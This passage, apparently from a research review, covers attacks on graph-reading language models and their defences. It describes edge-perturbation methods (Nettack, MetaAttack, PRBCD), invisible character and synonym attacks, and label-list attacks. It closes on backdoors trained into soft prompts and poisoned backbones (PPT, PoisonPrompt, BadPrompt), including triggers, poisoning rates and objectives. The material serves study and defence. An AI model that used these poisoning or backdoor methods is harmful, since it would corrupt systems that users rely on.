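| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

The sinks contributed almost nothing, but ordinary tokens mattered for LLaGA on all three datasets. For TEA-GLM, they mattered only on Arxiv, the dataset it was trained on. On the other two, removing two of its five graph tokens changed the score by less than a point. Its prompt also contains the paper's text, which may be enough on those datasets.

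Attention was also a poor guide to how the model used the graph. TEA-GLM's sinks were usually its first two graph tokens, but the later graph tokens received more attention. In LLaGA, padding received more attention when a paper had fewer real neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also mapped TEA-GLM's hidden states to their nearest vocabulary words. From about the twentieth layer on, the most common word at the sink positions was "paper", which describes every node in a citation graph.

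### Where the studies disagree

GTEval reports that graph tokens preserve task-relevant information, which seems to conflict with token collapse. In its two-dimensional plot of LLaGA's vectors for Cora, papers of the same class formed tighter clusters after the projector than before it. A network trained to predict citations did about as well with graph tokens as with the encoder's own vectors, and better than with random features. The backbones also gave the tokens a noticeable share of their attention.

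Collapsed tokens can still form clear clusters. For example, the tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 but are easy to separate on a plot. Di Francesco and colleagues found some information about the graph in G-Retriever's collapsed SceneGraphs tokens, where the correct graph had a median rank of 248 among 1,000 candidates, compared with 500 by chance. The citation test is weaker evidence that tokens preserve structure, because papers that cite each other tend to have similar text. A backbone that attends to padding may attend to other graph tokens without using them.

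LLaGA's prompt contains no text about the paper or its neighbours, so training can lower the loss only by putting useful information into the tokens. Zhang and colleagues changed edges in the input graphs and found that LLaGA's average accuracy on Cora and PubMed fell from 89.8% to 54.4%. The accuracy of TEA-GLM, which also receives the paper's text, stayed at 45.8% on PubMed and the 70-class version of Cora. This is consistent with the pruning results and suggests that whether the text duplicates the tokens' information matters more than whether a system uses graph tokens at all.

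## Testing with altered text, edges and labels

The simplest attacks on a language model that reads graphs use no trigger and aim only to lower its accuracy. An attacker might add citations to a graph, reword an abstract or reorder the list of possible answers. These changes also show what the model depends on, because altering something it ignores should not change its answers.

### How attackers choose edges

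Cora has 2,708 papers, so an attacker could add or delete a citation between any of about 3.7 million pairs of papers. Testing each change on a seven-billion-parameter language model would take too long, and an outsider may not have access to the model. Researchers instead attack a substitute model, or surrogate, usually a graph convolutional network (GCN), a basic kind of graph neural network. They then test whether the same attack works on the language model.

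Nettack chooses edges for one target node at a time. In their TrustGLM benchmark, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues write the surrogate's class scores as Â²XW. X contains the node features and W the trained weights. Â is the table of links, scaled so that multiplying by it mixes each node's features with its neighbours', and squaring it gives two steps of message passing. For a target node *v* whose original class is c₀, the attacker tries to increase

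L = max over c ≠ c₀ of ( [Â²XW]ᵥ,c − [Â²XW]ᵥ,c₀ ).

L is negative while the original class has the highest score and positive once another class scores higher. Nettack calculates how much each possible edge change would raise L, makes the best change and repeats until its budget runs out. To avoid notice, it keeps the distribution of links per node almost the same.

The earlier graph of three papers, with edges A–B and B–C, can illustrate one round of Nettack. Suppose the surrogate averages only once and picks the class with the larger value. Paper B's vector is (3, 1), so the surrogate labels it chemistry, and L is 1 − 3 = −2. Deleting A–B would change the vector to (3, 1.5) and L to −1.5. Deleting B–C would change the vector to (1.5, 1.5) and raise L to 0, so Nettack deletes B–C.

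MetaAttack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* that it treats the graph's edges like a training setting, such as the learning rate. It estimates how changing each edge would affect the surrogate's errors after training on the altered graph. This requires a gradient through the training process, called a meta-gradient. MetaAttack then makes the most damaging change and repeats the process.

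PRBCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) is designed for graphs with millions of nodes. It gives each possible edge change a value between 0 and 1, which makes gradient steps possible, and updates only a random block of these values at a time. After each step, it adjusts the values so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget. At the end, it samples the actual changes, using the values as probabilities. It can target one node (the local version) or the whole graph (the global version).

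### When an attack fails to transfer

A failed attack may mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* using TextFooler, which replaces individual words with similar ones. They chose the replacements by attacking a GCN that used the MiniLM text encoder. On Cora, the attack cut the accuracy of a GCN with the same encoder from 86.4% to 57.3%. A GCN with a different encoder, RoBERTa, fell only from 87.8% to 87.4%.

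They left MetaAttack out of their main tests for a similar reason. Against a GCN that used validation data, MetaAttack lowered accuracy on Cora from 82.9% to 77.9%. A simpler attack, which mostly links papers from different classes and unlinks papers from the same class, lowered it to 70.3%. But MetaAttack was slightly stronger on CiteSeer, so excluding it is justified partly by its inability to handle large graphs.

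### Converting accuracy into other measures

Papers report the damage from an attack in several ways. Relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

LLaGA's accuracy on Cora fell from 0.89 to 0.44, a relative drop of 51%, when Olatunji and colleagues changed the graph with MetaAttack at test time.

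These figures are consistent with more than one attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong. If the attack made 45 correct answers wrong and corrected none, the rate would also be 51%. If it made 50 correct answers wrong and corrected five that had been wrong, accuracy would still be 44%, but the success rate would be 50/89, or 56%.

The two measures match in the TrustGLM text attacks, which target only papers that the model first classified correctly, but they can differ in its edge attacks. When Nettack was used against another system, GraphTranslator, accuracy on Cora rose from 24.5% to 24.9%, while the reported success rate was 6.3%. Olatunji and colleagues call relative drop "attack success rate" in one of their comparisons.

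### Altered edges

Olatunji and colleagues tested two systems with frozen backbones, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, and let the attacker change 10% of the edges. In the evasion tests, they trained each system on the clean graph and changed the edges afterwards. In the poisoning tests, they changed the edges first and retrained the projector on the altered graph.

For LLaGA on Cora, Nettack lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.55 at test time, but only to 0.87 when the projector was retrained on the altered graph. MetaAttack lowered it to 0.44 at test time and 0.79 after retraining. On CiteSeer, GraphPrompter lost less accuracy than LLaGA, falling from 0.70 to 0.56 under MetaAttack at test time. The researchers concluded that poisoning has limited impact on these systems, which they attribute partly to the other information available to the language model. Retraining also lets the projector adapt to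 altered neighbourhoods, which it has not seen before in a test-time attack.

The researchers attribute LLaGA's greater weakness to its design. Changing an edge alters both the neighbours in LLaGA's template and the features computed from the graph's connections, while GraphPrompter's prompt still contains the unaltered text of the paper being classified. Replacing LLaGA's Vicuna backbone with Llama 2 made almost no difference, with scores of 0.44 and 0.43 under MetaAttack on Cora.

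LLaGA was also the more vulnerable system in the TrustGLM results. Nettack and local PRBCD created a separate altered graph for each paper or product in the test, while global PRBCD created one for all of them. The last column gives GraphPrompter's lowest score under any of these attacks.

| Dataset | LLaGA, clean | LLaGA, Nettack | LLaGA, local PRBCD | LLaGA, global PRBCD | GraphPrompter, clean | GraphPrompter, lowest |
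|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 74.9 | 67.7 | 60.5 |
| PubMed | 89.0 | 56.6 | 78.4 | 81.9 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| OGB-Products | 73.1 | 30.2 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 73.2 | not tested | 66.3 | 45.7 | 72.7 | 69.6 |

GraphPrompter's stability on PubMed is unsurprising, because its backbone did almost as well there without the graph.

The two teams disagree about how much damage Nettack does on PubMed. Olatunji and colleagues found that it lowered LLaGA from 0.90 to 0.84 and GraphPrompter from 0.90 to 0.81, whereas Zhang, Sheng and colleagues found that LLaGA collapsed and GraphPrompter barely changed. Each team trained its own systems and generated its own altered graphs, so the general pattern that LLaGA depends more on edges is better supported than any single figure.

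### Filling LLaGA's empty positions

An attacker who adds an edge can replace the padding in LLaGA's template with a real, irrelevant paper.

Olatunji and colleagues tried three versions of this attack. The first links the target to papers more than two steps away until no padding is left. The second adds one link to a hub, a distant paper with many connections. The third fills the empty positions with different hubs. The table shows LLaGA's accuracy for the two versions that use hubs.

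| Graph | Clean | One hub, retrained | One hub, at test time | Several hubs, retrained | Several hubs, at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| CiteSeer | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| PubMed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| ArXiv | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

On Cora, one link to a hub at test time lowered accuracy more than filling the padding with ordinary distant papers, which left accuracy at 0.42. This is probably because a hub brings its own neighbours into the ten positions below it.

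The researchers describe these attacks as more effective than MetaAttack, which reached 0.44 on Cora. But MetaAttack could change at most 10% of the edges, while the published procedure for filling the padding sets no such limit. On PubMed, MetaAttack was slightly stronger even with that limit, at 0.73 compared with 0.76.

ArXiv is an exception to the claim that poisoning does little. Retraining on the altered graph lowered accuracy there to between 0.42 and 0.50, a much larger drop than the same changes caused at test time. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that something about the graph's structure is responsible but don't identify it. Their claim therefore holds for edge changes by Nettack and MetaAttack on the three smaller graphs, but not for every attack on edges.

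### Characters that look the same to people

The claim also fails once the text changes. Olatunji and colleagues altered the characters the language model receives in two ways that a person reading the screen is unlikely to notice. One method replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. The other stores characters in the wrong order and adds invisible control characters that make them display in the right order.

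The attacker doesn't need access to the graph system. The researchers chose alterations that made a model mistranslate the text from English into French, on the theory that text that translates badly will also lose its meaning for other models. They limited the changes to 10% of the average text length. Their combined attack added MetaAttack's edge changes to both kinds of alteration.

| Change | When | LLaGA, CiteSeer | GraphPrompter, CiteSeer | LLaGA, PubMed | GraphPrompter, PubMed |
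|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edges only | Before training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Look-alike letters | Before training | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Reordered characters | Before training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Edges and text | Before training | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Edges only | At test time | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Look-alike letters | At test time | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
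| Reordered characters | At test time | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Edges and text | At test time | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Poisoning the edges lowered LLaGA's score on PubMed by one point, while poisoning both edges and text lowered it by 51. GraphPrompter's unaltered text had protected it from edge attacks, but it loses that protection when an attack alters the text. In the CiteSeer poisoning test with reordered characters, GraphPrompter did worse than LLaGA.

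Some scores are worse than random guessing. PubMed has three classes, so a guess would be right about a third of the time, but LLaGA scored 0.12 under the combined attack. Lost information alone would not normally push a score that low. The altered input may have steered the model towards wrong classes, or the model may have stopped giving valid class names, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

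A newer attack coordinates its changes to the text and the edges so that both support the same false conclusion. *S-GAP* (2026) argues that models can more easily ignore changes that don't fit together. Across four datasets and three graph-reading language models, its method raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.02% over the strongest earlier attacks.

### Word substitution

The TrustGLM text attacks replace words with others of similar meaning, so the text still makes sense to a reader. Two methods, HLBB and TextHoaxer, repeatedly query the target system and receive only the predicted class. They search for a version that changes the prediction but stays as close as possible to the original. HLBB mutates and recombines a population of candidate texts. TextHoaxer works on one candidate and represents the changes as shifts in the word vectors.

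These attacks query the target instead of relying on transfer. Because querying is slow, the researchers sampled 10% of the papers or products that each system had classified correctly and repeated the test three times. The table gives the results for TextHoaxer on two of the four datasets.

| System and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 87.8 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
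| GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7 | 41.5 | 38.7 |
| GraphTranslator, Cora | 24.5 | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 89.0 | 62.8 | 29.4 |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 94.4 | 72.2 | 23.5 |
| GraphTranslator, PubMed | 64.1 | 50.7 | 21.0 |

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues attribute the low success rates of attacks on GraphTranslator to its stronger use of the graph. On Cora, however, GraphTranslator classified only a quarter of the papers correctly before any attack. A system whose answers barely depend on the text may be hard to fool with a changed word and still be of little use. On PubMed, where GraphTranslator works better, attacks succeeded about as often against it as against GraphPrompter. Lei and colleagues compare only systems with similar accuracy on unaltered data, because otherwise the robustness results would be hard to interpret.

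### Changes to the label list

The last set of TrustGLM attacks alters the list of candidate answers and leaves the graph and its text unchanged. It mainly measures brittleness. One test shuffles the labels, another adds wrong labels from a related field, and a third adds wrong labels from an unrelated field. These tests cover all six datasets, although GraphPrompter's prompt for OGB-Arxiv has no label list to alter. In the last column, the list has as many unrelated labels as real ones, and the unrelated labels come first.

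| System and dataset | Original list | Shuffled list | Unrelated labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphPrompter, Amazon-Computers | 78.3 | 57.8 | 20.9 |
| GraphPrompter, Amazon-Sports | 92.0 | 78.9 | 66.9 |
| GraphPrompter, OGB-Products | 80.0 | 63.7 | 34.2 |
| GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7 | 53.1 | 60.3 |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 94.4 | 94.6 | 93.4 |
| LLaGA, Amazon-Computers | 87.4 | 81.9 | 77.7 |
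| LLaGA, Amazon-Sports | 91.3 | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| LLaGA, OGB-Products | 73.1 | 73.4 | 67.3 |
| LLaGA, Cora | 87.8 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 89.0 | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| LLaGA, OGB-Arxiv | 73.2 | 69.6 | 72.6 |

The position of the unrelated labels mattered more than their presence. When the same labels came after the real ones, GraphPrompter scored 69.3% on Amazon-Computers instead of 20.9%. It had evidently learned to rely on the labels' positions in the list. The shuffled results come from a single random order, so another order could give different scores.

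LLaGA looks robust to changes in the order of the label list, but its GTEval results suggest that this is because it barely uses its instructions.

### The trade-off between text and structure

Lei and colleagues compared ordinary graph neural networks, graph networks designed to resist attack, and language models that take graph input. Their ten datasets cover academic papers, web pages, social networks and online shops. The language-model systems were LLaGA, GraphGPT and SFT-neighbor. SFT-neighbor has no soft prompt. It reads the text of a node and up to six neighbours, and its language model is fine-tuned with LoRA rather than frozen.

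The attack changed 20% of the edges at test time, with a GCN as the surrogate. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, this cut a GCN's accuracy from 84.9% to 31.5%. LLaGA scored 67.0% on the altered graph and SFT-neighbor scored 84.1%. The surrogate used simple word counts as features. When it used the same text encoder as LLaGA instead, LLaGA's score fell to 60.5%.

For the text attack, another language model rewrote the text of 40% of the test nodes so that it no longer fitted the node's original class or its neighbours' classes. The last column below shows the score SFT-neighbor would get if it misclassified every rewritten node and did as well as before on the others.

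| Dataset | Clean | Edges changed | 40% of texts rewritten | If every rewritten node were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.3 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 53.0 |
| CiteSeer | 76.2 | 71.5 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| PubMed | 95.1 | 94.7 | 72.3 | 57.0 |
| WikiCS | 87.8 | 86.0 | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| History (books) | 86.8 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 52.1 |

On CiteSeer and WikiCS, the system seems to have classified nodes by their new text almost every time. On Cora, the neighbours' text apparently kept many of the answers correct. This attack differs greatly from swapping a few synonyms, because a paper whose abstract now describes another subject no longer has an obvious correct class. The test measures whether a system relies more on a node's text than on its neighbours when the two disagree.

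Ordinary graph networks and LLaGA, by contrast, held up better against rewritten text than against altered edges. Robust graph networks that ignore links between dissimilar nodes resisted edge attacks but did badly when the text changed, because altered text makes genuine neighbours look dissimilar. Lei and colleagues call this a trade-off between text and structure robustness. The trade-off also depends on the data, since edge attacks did little damage on PubMed, where the text is usually enough, and more on product graphs, where neighbours matter.

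LLaGA withstood text attacks relatively well in Lei and colleagues' tests but suffered heavy losses in TrustGLM, which used a different kind of attack. TrustGLM's attack, TextHoaxer, searches for words that change LLaGA's own prediction. Lei and colleagues rewrote texts without checking its predictions and left most of the neighbours' texts intact. Those neighbours can compensate for one bad text, but they don't protect LLaGA from an attacker who can test each change first.

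Poisoned text widened the gap between the types of system. With 80% of the training texts replaced, SFT-neighbor lost 25% of its accuracy on CiteSeer, compared with 5% to 10% for most graph networks. Systems that use a language model only to produce node features seem safer against poisoning. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) found them more robust than a system with simpler text features.

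### Attacks on unfamiliar graphs

In all these tests, the systems had trained on the kind of graph they later classified. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 systems, without further training, to graphs that were not in their training data. Five of the systems use graph tokens. On average, altered edges reduced those five systems' accuracy by 2.45%, and rewritten text reduced it by 20.27%. Systems that predict with a graph network lost more accuracy to altered edges (18.37%) than to rewritten text (8.28%).

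Individual models differed widely from the average for edges. GraphGPT lost about 15% and GOFA 14%, while TEA-GLM and UniGTE became more accurate. Some of the clean scores were also too low to support conclusions about robustness. LLaGA classified 14.76% of Cora papers correctly, about what random guessing among seven classes would achieve. On Instagram profiles, which have two classes, it scored 21.3% on the clean graph and 34.9% under the strongest edge attack, both too low to show that it could do the task.

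*ZeroGAR* also compared backbones in systems that receive the graph as text. Three newer models lost almost nothing when edges were altered but over 22% when text was rewritten, while the older Vicuna lost 13% and 16%, respectively. A more capable model seems to rely more on the text, which makes it less vulnerable to altered edges but more vulnerable to altered text.

### Defences and what they recover

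The table compares accuracy, in percent, with and without the main defences. The GaLGuard rows show poisoning tests, in which the projector was retrained on the altered graph.

| Attack | Defence | System and dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | Training on altered texts | LLaGA, Cora | 87.8 | 46.7 | 67.9 |
| TextHoaxer | Training on altered texts | GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7 | 41.5 | 49.8 |
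| Nettack | Adversarial training (PGD) | LLaGA, Cora | 87.8 | 50.0 | 36.5 |
| Nettack | Adversarial training (PGD) | GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffling during training | GraphPrompter, Amazon-Computers | 78.3 | 57.8 | 76.3 |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffling during training | GraphPrompter, Amazon-Sports | 92.0 | 78.9 | 87.2 |
| MetaAttack | GaLGuard | GraphPrompter, CiteSeer | 70 | 65 | 68 |
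| MetaAttack | GaLGuard | GraphPrompter, PubMed | 90 | 85 | 89 |

Training on altered texts recovered about half of LLaGA's lost accuracy and a third of GraphPrompter's. The developer has to run the attack on the training set first, which takes many queries per text. The same attack method also produced both the training and test alterations, so the defence may work less well against a new one.

Adversarial training for edge attacks works on vectors instead of actual edges. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes an input *x* to the projector or graph encoder, shifts it in the direction that most increases the loss J, and trains on both versions:

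loss = α J(x) + (1 − α) J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)).

The number ε sets the size of the shift, and α sets the relative weight of the two versions. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the shift several times in smaller, bounded steps, so training takes more computation.

Part of GraphPrompter's gain came from the model improving overall. FGSM raised its accuracy on Cora from 67.7% to 72.7% on clean data and from 60.5% to 62.6% under Nettack, so the gap grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points. PGD narrowed the gap to 4.6 points. Both methods worsened LLaGA's results under Nettack. Training with small shifts to its input vectors may prepare it poorly for an attack that replaces whole neighbours.

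Shuffling the label order during training takes the least compute of the defences, because it only reorders a list. It nearly removed the effect of shuffling at test time, but it lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy on the original order from 78.3% to 74.2% on Amazon-Computers and from 92.0% to 86.0% on Amazon-Sports. Part of the original accuracy may have come from the fixed order. On Cora, the defence slightly improved accuracy on the original order.

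GaLGuard, the defence proposed by Olatunji and colleagues, repairs the text first and then the graph. GPT-4 Turbo checks the text for look-alike or reordered characters and corrects it. The system then deletes edges between nodes whose text vectors have low cosine similarity, and gives less weight to suspicious neighbours during message passing. For LLaGA, it deletes the edges while building the neighbour template. The order matters because uncorrected text makes the similarity scores unreliable.

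GaLGuard raised LLaGA's accuracy on Cora under a test-time MetaAttack from 0.44 to at least 0.62, still well below the 0.89 it reached on clean data. MetaAttack changes only edges, so this experiment didn't test whether the text corrector can repair altered text. The reported scores therefore don't measure how well GaLGuard handles the combined attack that motivated it.

The text corrector is also the expensive part, because checking every paper in PubMed would take 19,717 calls to a commercial language model. It could introduce new errors when it rewrites an abstract. Ordinary software can flag the invisible control characters much more cheaply, but deleting them would leave the letters in the wrong order, so a suspicious text would still need to be repaired or replaced with a clean copy.

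An attacker can get around a defence that deletes links between dissimilar nodes by adding or removing only edges between nodes similar enough to pass the filter. Lei and colleagues found that this attack worked best against GNNGuard, the graph-network defence that GaLGuard adapts, when the attacker's similarity threshold was close to the defender's, so keeping the threshold secret or varying it might help. The attack was usually weaker against other defences.

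Their own defence, SFT-auto, fine-tunes a language model to classify nodes and detect suspicious text. Some of its training examples contain text swapped in from another class, with "text_attacked" as the correct answer. When the model flags a node, it ignores the node's text and classifies the node from its neighbours. If the text is not flagged but over half of the neighbours look dissimilar, it keeps the text and filters the neighbours.

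SFT-auto was the most balanced system in the comparison. It needs up to 1.3 times as many training examples, plus a second pass through the language model for each flagged node. However, its training examples closely resemble the rewritten texts in the test, and a few substituted synonyms would be much harder to detect. The method also changes the language model's weights, so it can't directly protect a system whose language model has to stay frozen.

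## Backdoors in trained prompts and in the frozen model beneath them

A backdoor attacker corrupts the system beforehand, whereas an attacker who alters text or edges targets a system that its developer trained honestly. On text tasks, a backdoor can enter a soft-prompted model in three ways.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Where the backdoor ends up | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training examples | Some of the data used to train the prompt | The prompt | Retraining the prompt on clean data |
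| Trojaned prompt | The finished prompt, before release | The prompt | Deleting the prompt |
| Backdoored backbone | The backbone, before release | The backbone's weights | Replacing the backbone, or sometimes retraining its weights |

Graph encoders and the modules that compute prompts from graphs can carry backdoors too, but the text experiments came first and are simpler.

### Training a backdoor into a prompt

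Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, used ordinary prompt tuning on data they had tampered with. They copied some training examples, inserted a rare word into each copy as the trigger, and changed the label to the one they wanted. With the backbone frozen, they then looked for the prompt P that minimises

L(P) = Σ loss(P, clean text, correct label) + Σ loss(P, text with trigger, attacker's label).

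The first sum keeps the prompt useful, and the second ties the trigger to the attacker's label. The paper defines the second sum as a count of failures, but gradient descent needs a smoother objective, such as the usual loss on the relabelled examples.

Du and colleagues consider an attacker who trains a prompt on poisoned data and uploads it for others to use. The training procedure itself is ordinary, so an honest developer who trained on the same data should get much the same prompt. The experiment therefore also shows what poisoned examples alone can do.

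The backbones were the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, all from 2018 or 2019. Each prompt had 20 vectors, and the number of poisoned examples was 10% of the clean total. Attack success is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that received the attacker's label. The table gives selected results.

| Dataset and backbone | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success, clean prompt | Attack success, backdoored prompt |
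|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews), BERT | 90.7 | 90.5 | 10.5 | 100 |
| IMDB (film reviews), RoBERTa | 93.9 | 94.0 | 4.4 | 99.4 |
| Enron (spam), BERT | 98.7 | 98.7 | 3.5 | 100 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), BERT | 54.5 | 54.2 | 35.6 | 100 |
| RTE, RoBERTa | 62.8 | 65.3 | 43.8 | 99.3 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?), T5 | 92.5 | 81.4 | 10.1 | 100 |

The clean prompts also have a nonzero attack success rate because some of their mistakes happen to match the attacker's label. On RTE, this happens on over a third of the triggered inputs. T5's loss of 11 points on QNLI would probably alert a user who knew what score to expect.

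On SST-2, the attack still worked when only 0.5% of the examples were poisoned, or about 300 in a dataset of 60,000. At 0.2%, or about 120 examples, success with 20 prompt vectors ranged from 11% on RoBERTa to 72% on T5. Longer prompts usually helped the attacker at these low rates, and with 50 vectors, success on RoBERTa rose to 82%. At 0.1%, the attack mostly failed.

An attacker who doesn't have the user's data may have to train the prompt on another dataset. When Du and colleagues trained prompts on SST-2 and used them on the longer reviews in IMDB, attack success was 98% on T5 but only 31% on RoBERTa. On spam and abuse detection, the same prompts had success rates of 83% to 100%, but their clean accuracy was between 18% and 70%, low enough that few users would have kept them. Some of that success may not come from the trigger, because a prompt that gives nearly every message the same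 label could score just as highly. The paper doesn't report the rate without the trigger for these tests.

### How so few numbers can hold a conditional rule

Du and colleagues also reached 99% attack success with a single vector, which has 768 numbers in these models. So few numbers can encode a rule such as "if this word appears, give that label" because the frozen backbone already computes different hidden states for texts with and without the rare word, and it can already produce every label. The prompt only has to connect the hidden states for texts containing the word to the attacker's chosen label.

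A network with one trained number can do this. Suppose a frozen model scores a review as

score = a − 5 × max(0, r + p − 1),

and calls it positive if the score is above zero. Here *a* is the review's sentiment, *r* is 1 if the rare word is present and 0 if it isn't, and *p* is the prompt. With *p* = 0, the second term is always zero, so a review with *a* = 2 scores 2 whether or not it contains the word. With *p* = 1, the review still scores 2 without the word, but it scores 2 − 5 = −3 with it. Changing *p* has switched on a conditional behaviour, and the weights in the formula are the same as before.

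A real backbone has many thousands of units with thresholds like this one. Training has to find vectors that push the right units over their thresholds only when the trigger is present.

The backdoor can also be much easier to learn than the task. With the same prompt, BERT scored 54% on RTE, barely better than guessing between two answers, but responded to the trigger every time.

One prompt can hold several backdoors. Du and colleagues tested this on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews labelled with five grades. They trained five triggers into one 20-vector prompt, with one trigger for each grade. Average attack success was above 99% on all three backbones. Clean accuracy barely changed on BERT (49.9% before and 49.4% after) but fell from 55.1% to 42.0% on T5, although Du and colleagues report that the backdoors didn't damage it.

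### Choosing a trigger to suit the model

A fixed rare word may not be the easiest trigger for a particular backbone. Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, optimise the trigger τ along with the prompt, as two nested problems:

For each trigger τ, P*(τ) is the prompt with the lowest task loss. The trigger τ* is the one with the lowest backdoor loss when each candidate τ is paired with its own prompt P*(τ).

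Gradient descent solves the first problem. The second requires choosing words, which can't be adjusted in small steps, so the method uses gradients to shortlist candidates and keeps the one that succeeds most often. It takes the attacker's answers from words to which the frozen model already assigns high probability in the answer position, excluding the correct ones. Selecting the words and answers this way reduces how much the prompt has to do.

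Yao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B on six classification datasets. The models stayed frozen, and the soft prompts had 10 to 32 vectors. Between 97% and 100% of triggered inputs produced one of the attacker's answers. Clean accuracy fell by less than ten points in every case. They call this drop modest, but a user could easily notice a loss close to ten points.

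Backdoors also worked in prompts made of four ordinary tokens found by automatic search, so they don't require continuous vectors, though they were more reliable in soft prompts. With LLaMA on MNLI, which has three possible answers, such a prompt reached only 46.5% clean accuracy but 93.2% attack success.

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on prompts trained on very little data. The attacker is a service provider that trains a model for a customer who uploads 16 examples per class. With so few examples, poisoning easily ruins the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Two older attacks had the highest success rates in the paper's tests, but they left clean accuracy on the two-class datasets at about 50%, no better than guessing.

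Their method starts with combinations of words from the target class's own examples and keeps those that a clean model links most strongly to that class. It then drops any whose hidden states resemble examples from other classes, because such triggers cause mistakes on clean inputs. Finally, it learns which trigger suits each input. To make that choice trainable, it blends the candidates' vectors with weights

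βᵢ = softmax( (log αᵢ + Gᵢ) / t ),

where αᵢ is the current probability of choosing trigger *i*, Gᵢ is random noise and *t* is a temperature. A low temperature makes the blend close to a single trigger.

The table shows the results for RoBERTa-large with P-tuning and with DART, another method that trains prompt vectors. Attack success is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassified when the trigger was added.

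| Dataset | DART, clean accuracy | DART, attack success | P-tuning, clean accuracy | P-tuning, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.0 | 97.1 | 92.2 | 99.2 |
| MR (film reviews) | 87.2 | 97.1 | 85.0 | 98.1 |
| CR (product reviews) | 90.6 | 94.6 | 89.5 | 95.9 |
| SUBJ (opinion or fact) | 90.3 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 97.5 |
| TREC (type of question) | 85.5 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 90.4 |

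The filter for misleading triggers mattered most on TREC, where DART's clean accuracy fell to 68.1% without it. Cai and colleagues poisoned two to ten of the 32 examples (6% to 31%) on the two-class datasets. They report that two were enough for over 97% success on three of the datasets.

These results are weaker evidence about soft prompts than the title suggests, because the training objective covers the backbone's weights as well as the prompt, so some of the backdoor may be in the backbone. The triggers are also words that a clean model already associates with the target class, so adding them to a review could change a clean model's answer too. The main results table has no clean-model baseline to rule this out, and neither does the one in *PoisonPrompt*.

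### Would anyone use somebody else's prompt?

Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, doubt that trojaned prompts are a realistic threat. They argue that training a prompt takes few enough resources for users to do it themselves, and that an attacker needs the user's data or similar data. But Du and colleagues had already pointed out that public toolkits let people load prompts trained by others. Yao and colleagues point to a marketplace for prompts, although it sells text prompts rather than soft ones.

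The sceptics are probably right about a 20-vector prompt that sorts reviews. Their argument is weaker for prompts that take a lot of computing power to train, such as prefixes that store long documents, because people have a reason to share them. It also doesn't apply to a customer who pays a provider to do the training.

### When the backdoor is in the backbone

Most users download their backbone. If it contains a backdoor, training a clean soft prompt leaves the poisoned weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning on clean data changes those weights and can gradually erase the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which is usually unwanted but protects the user here.

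In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations. They poisoned whole models with 800 to 1,500 examples until the trigger worked over 95% of the time, then trained the models on clean data as a user would. In the tests below, the attacker had data for a related task but not the user's own dataset. The figures are attack success rates for LLaMA-7B after the clean training.

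| Dataset and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2, sentence structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
| CR, rare word | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CR, fixed sentence | 90.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
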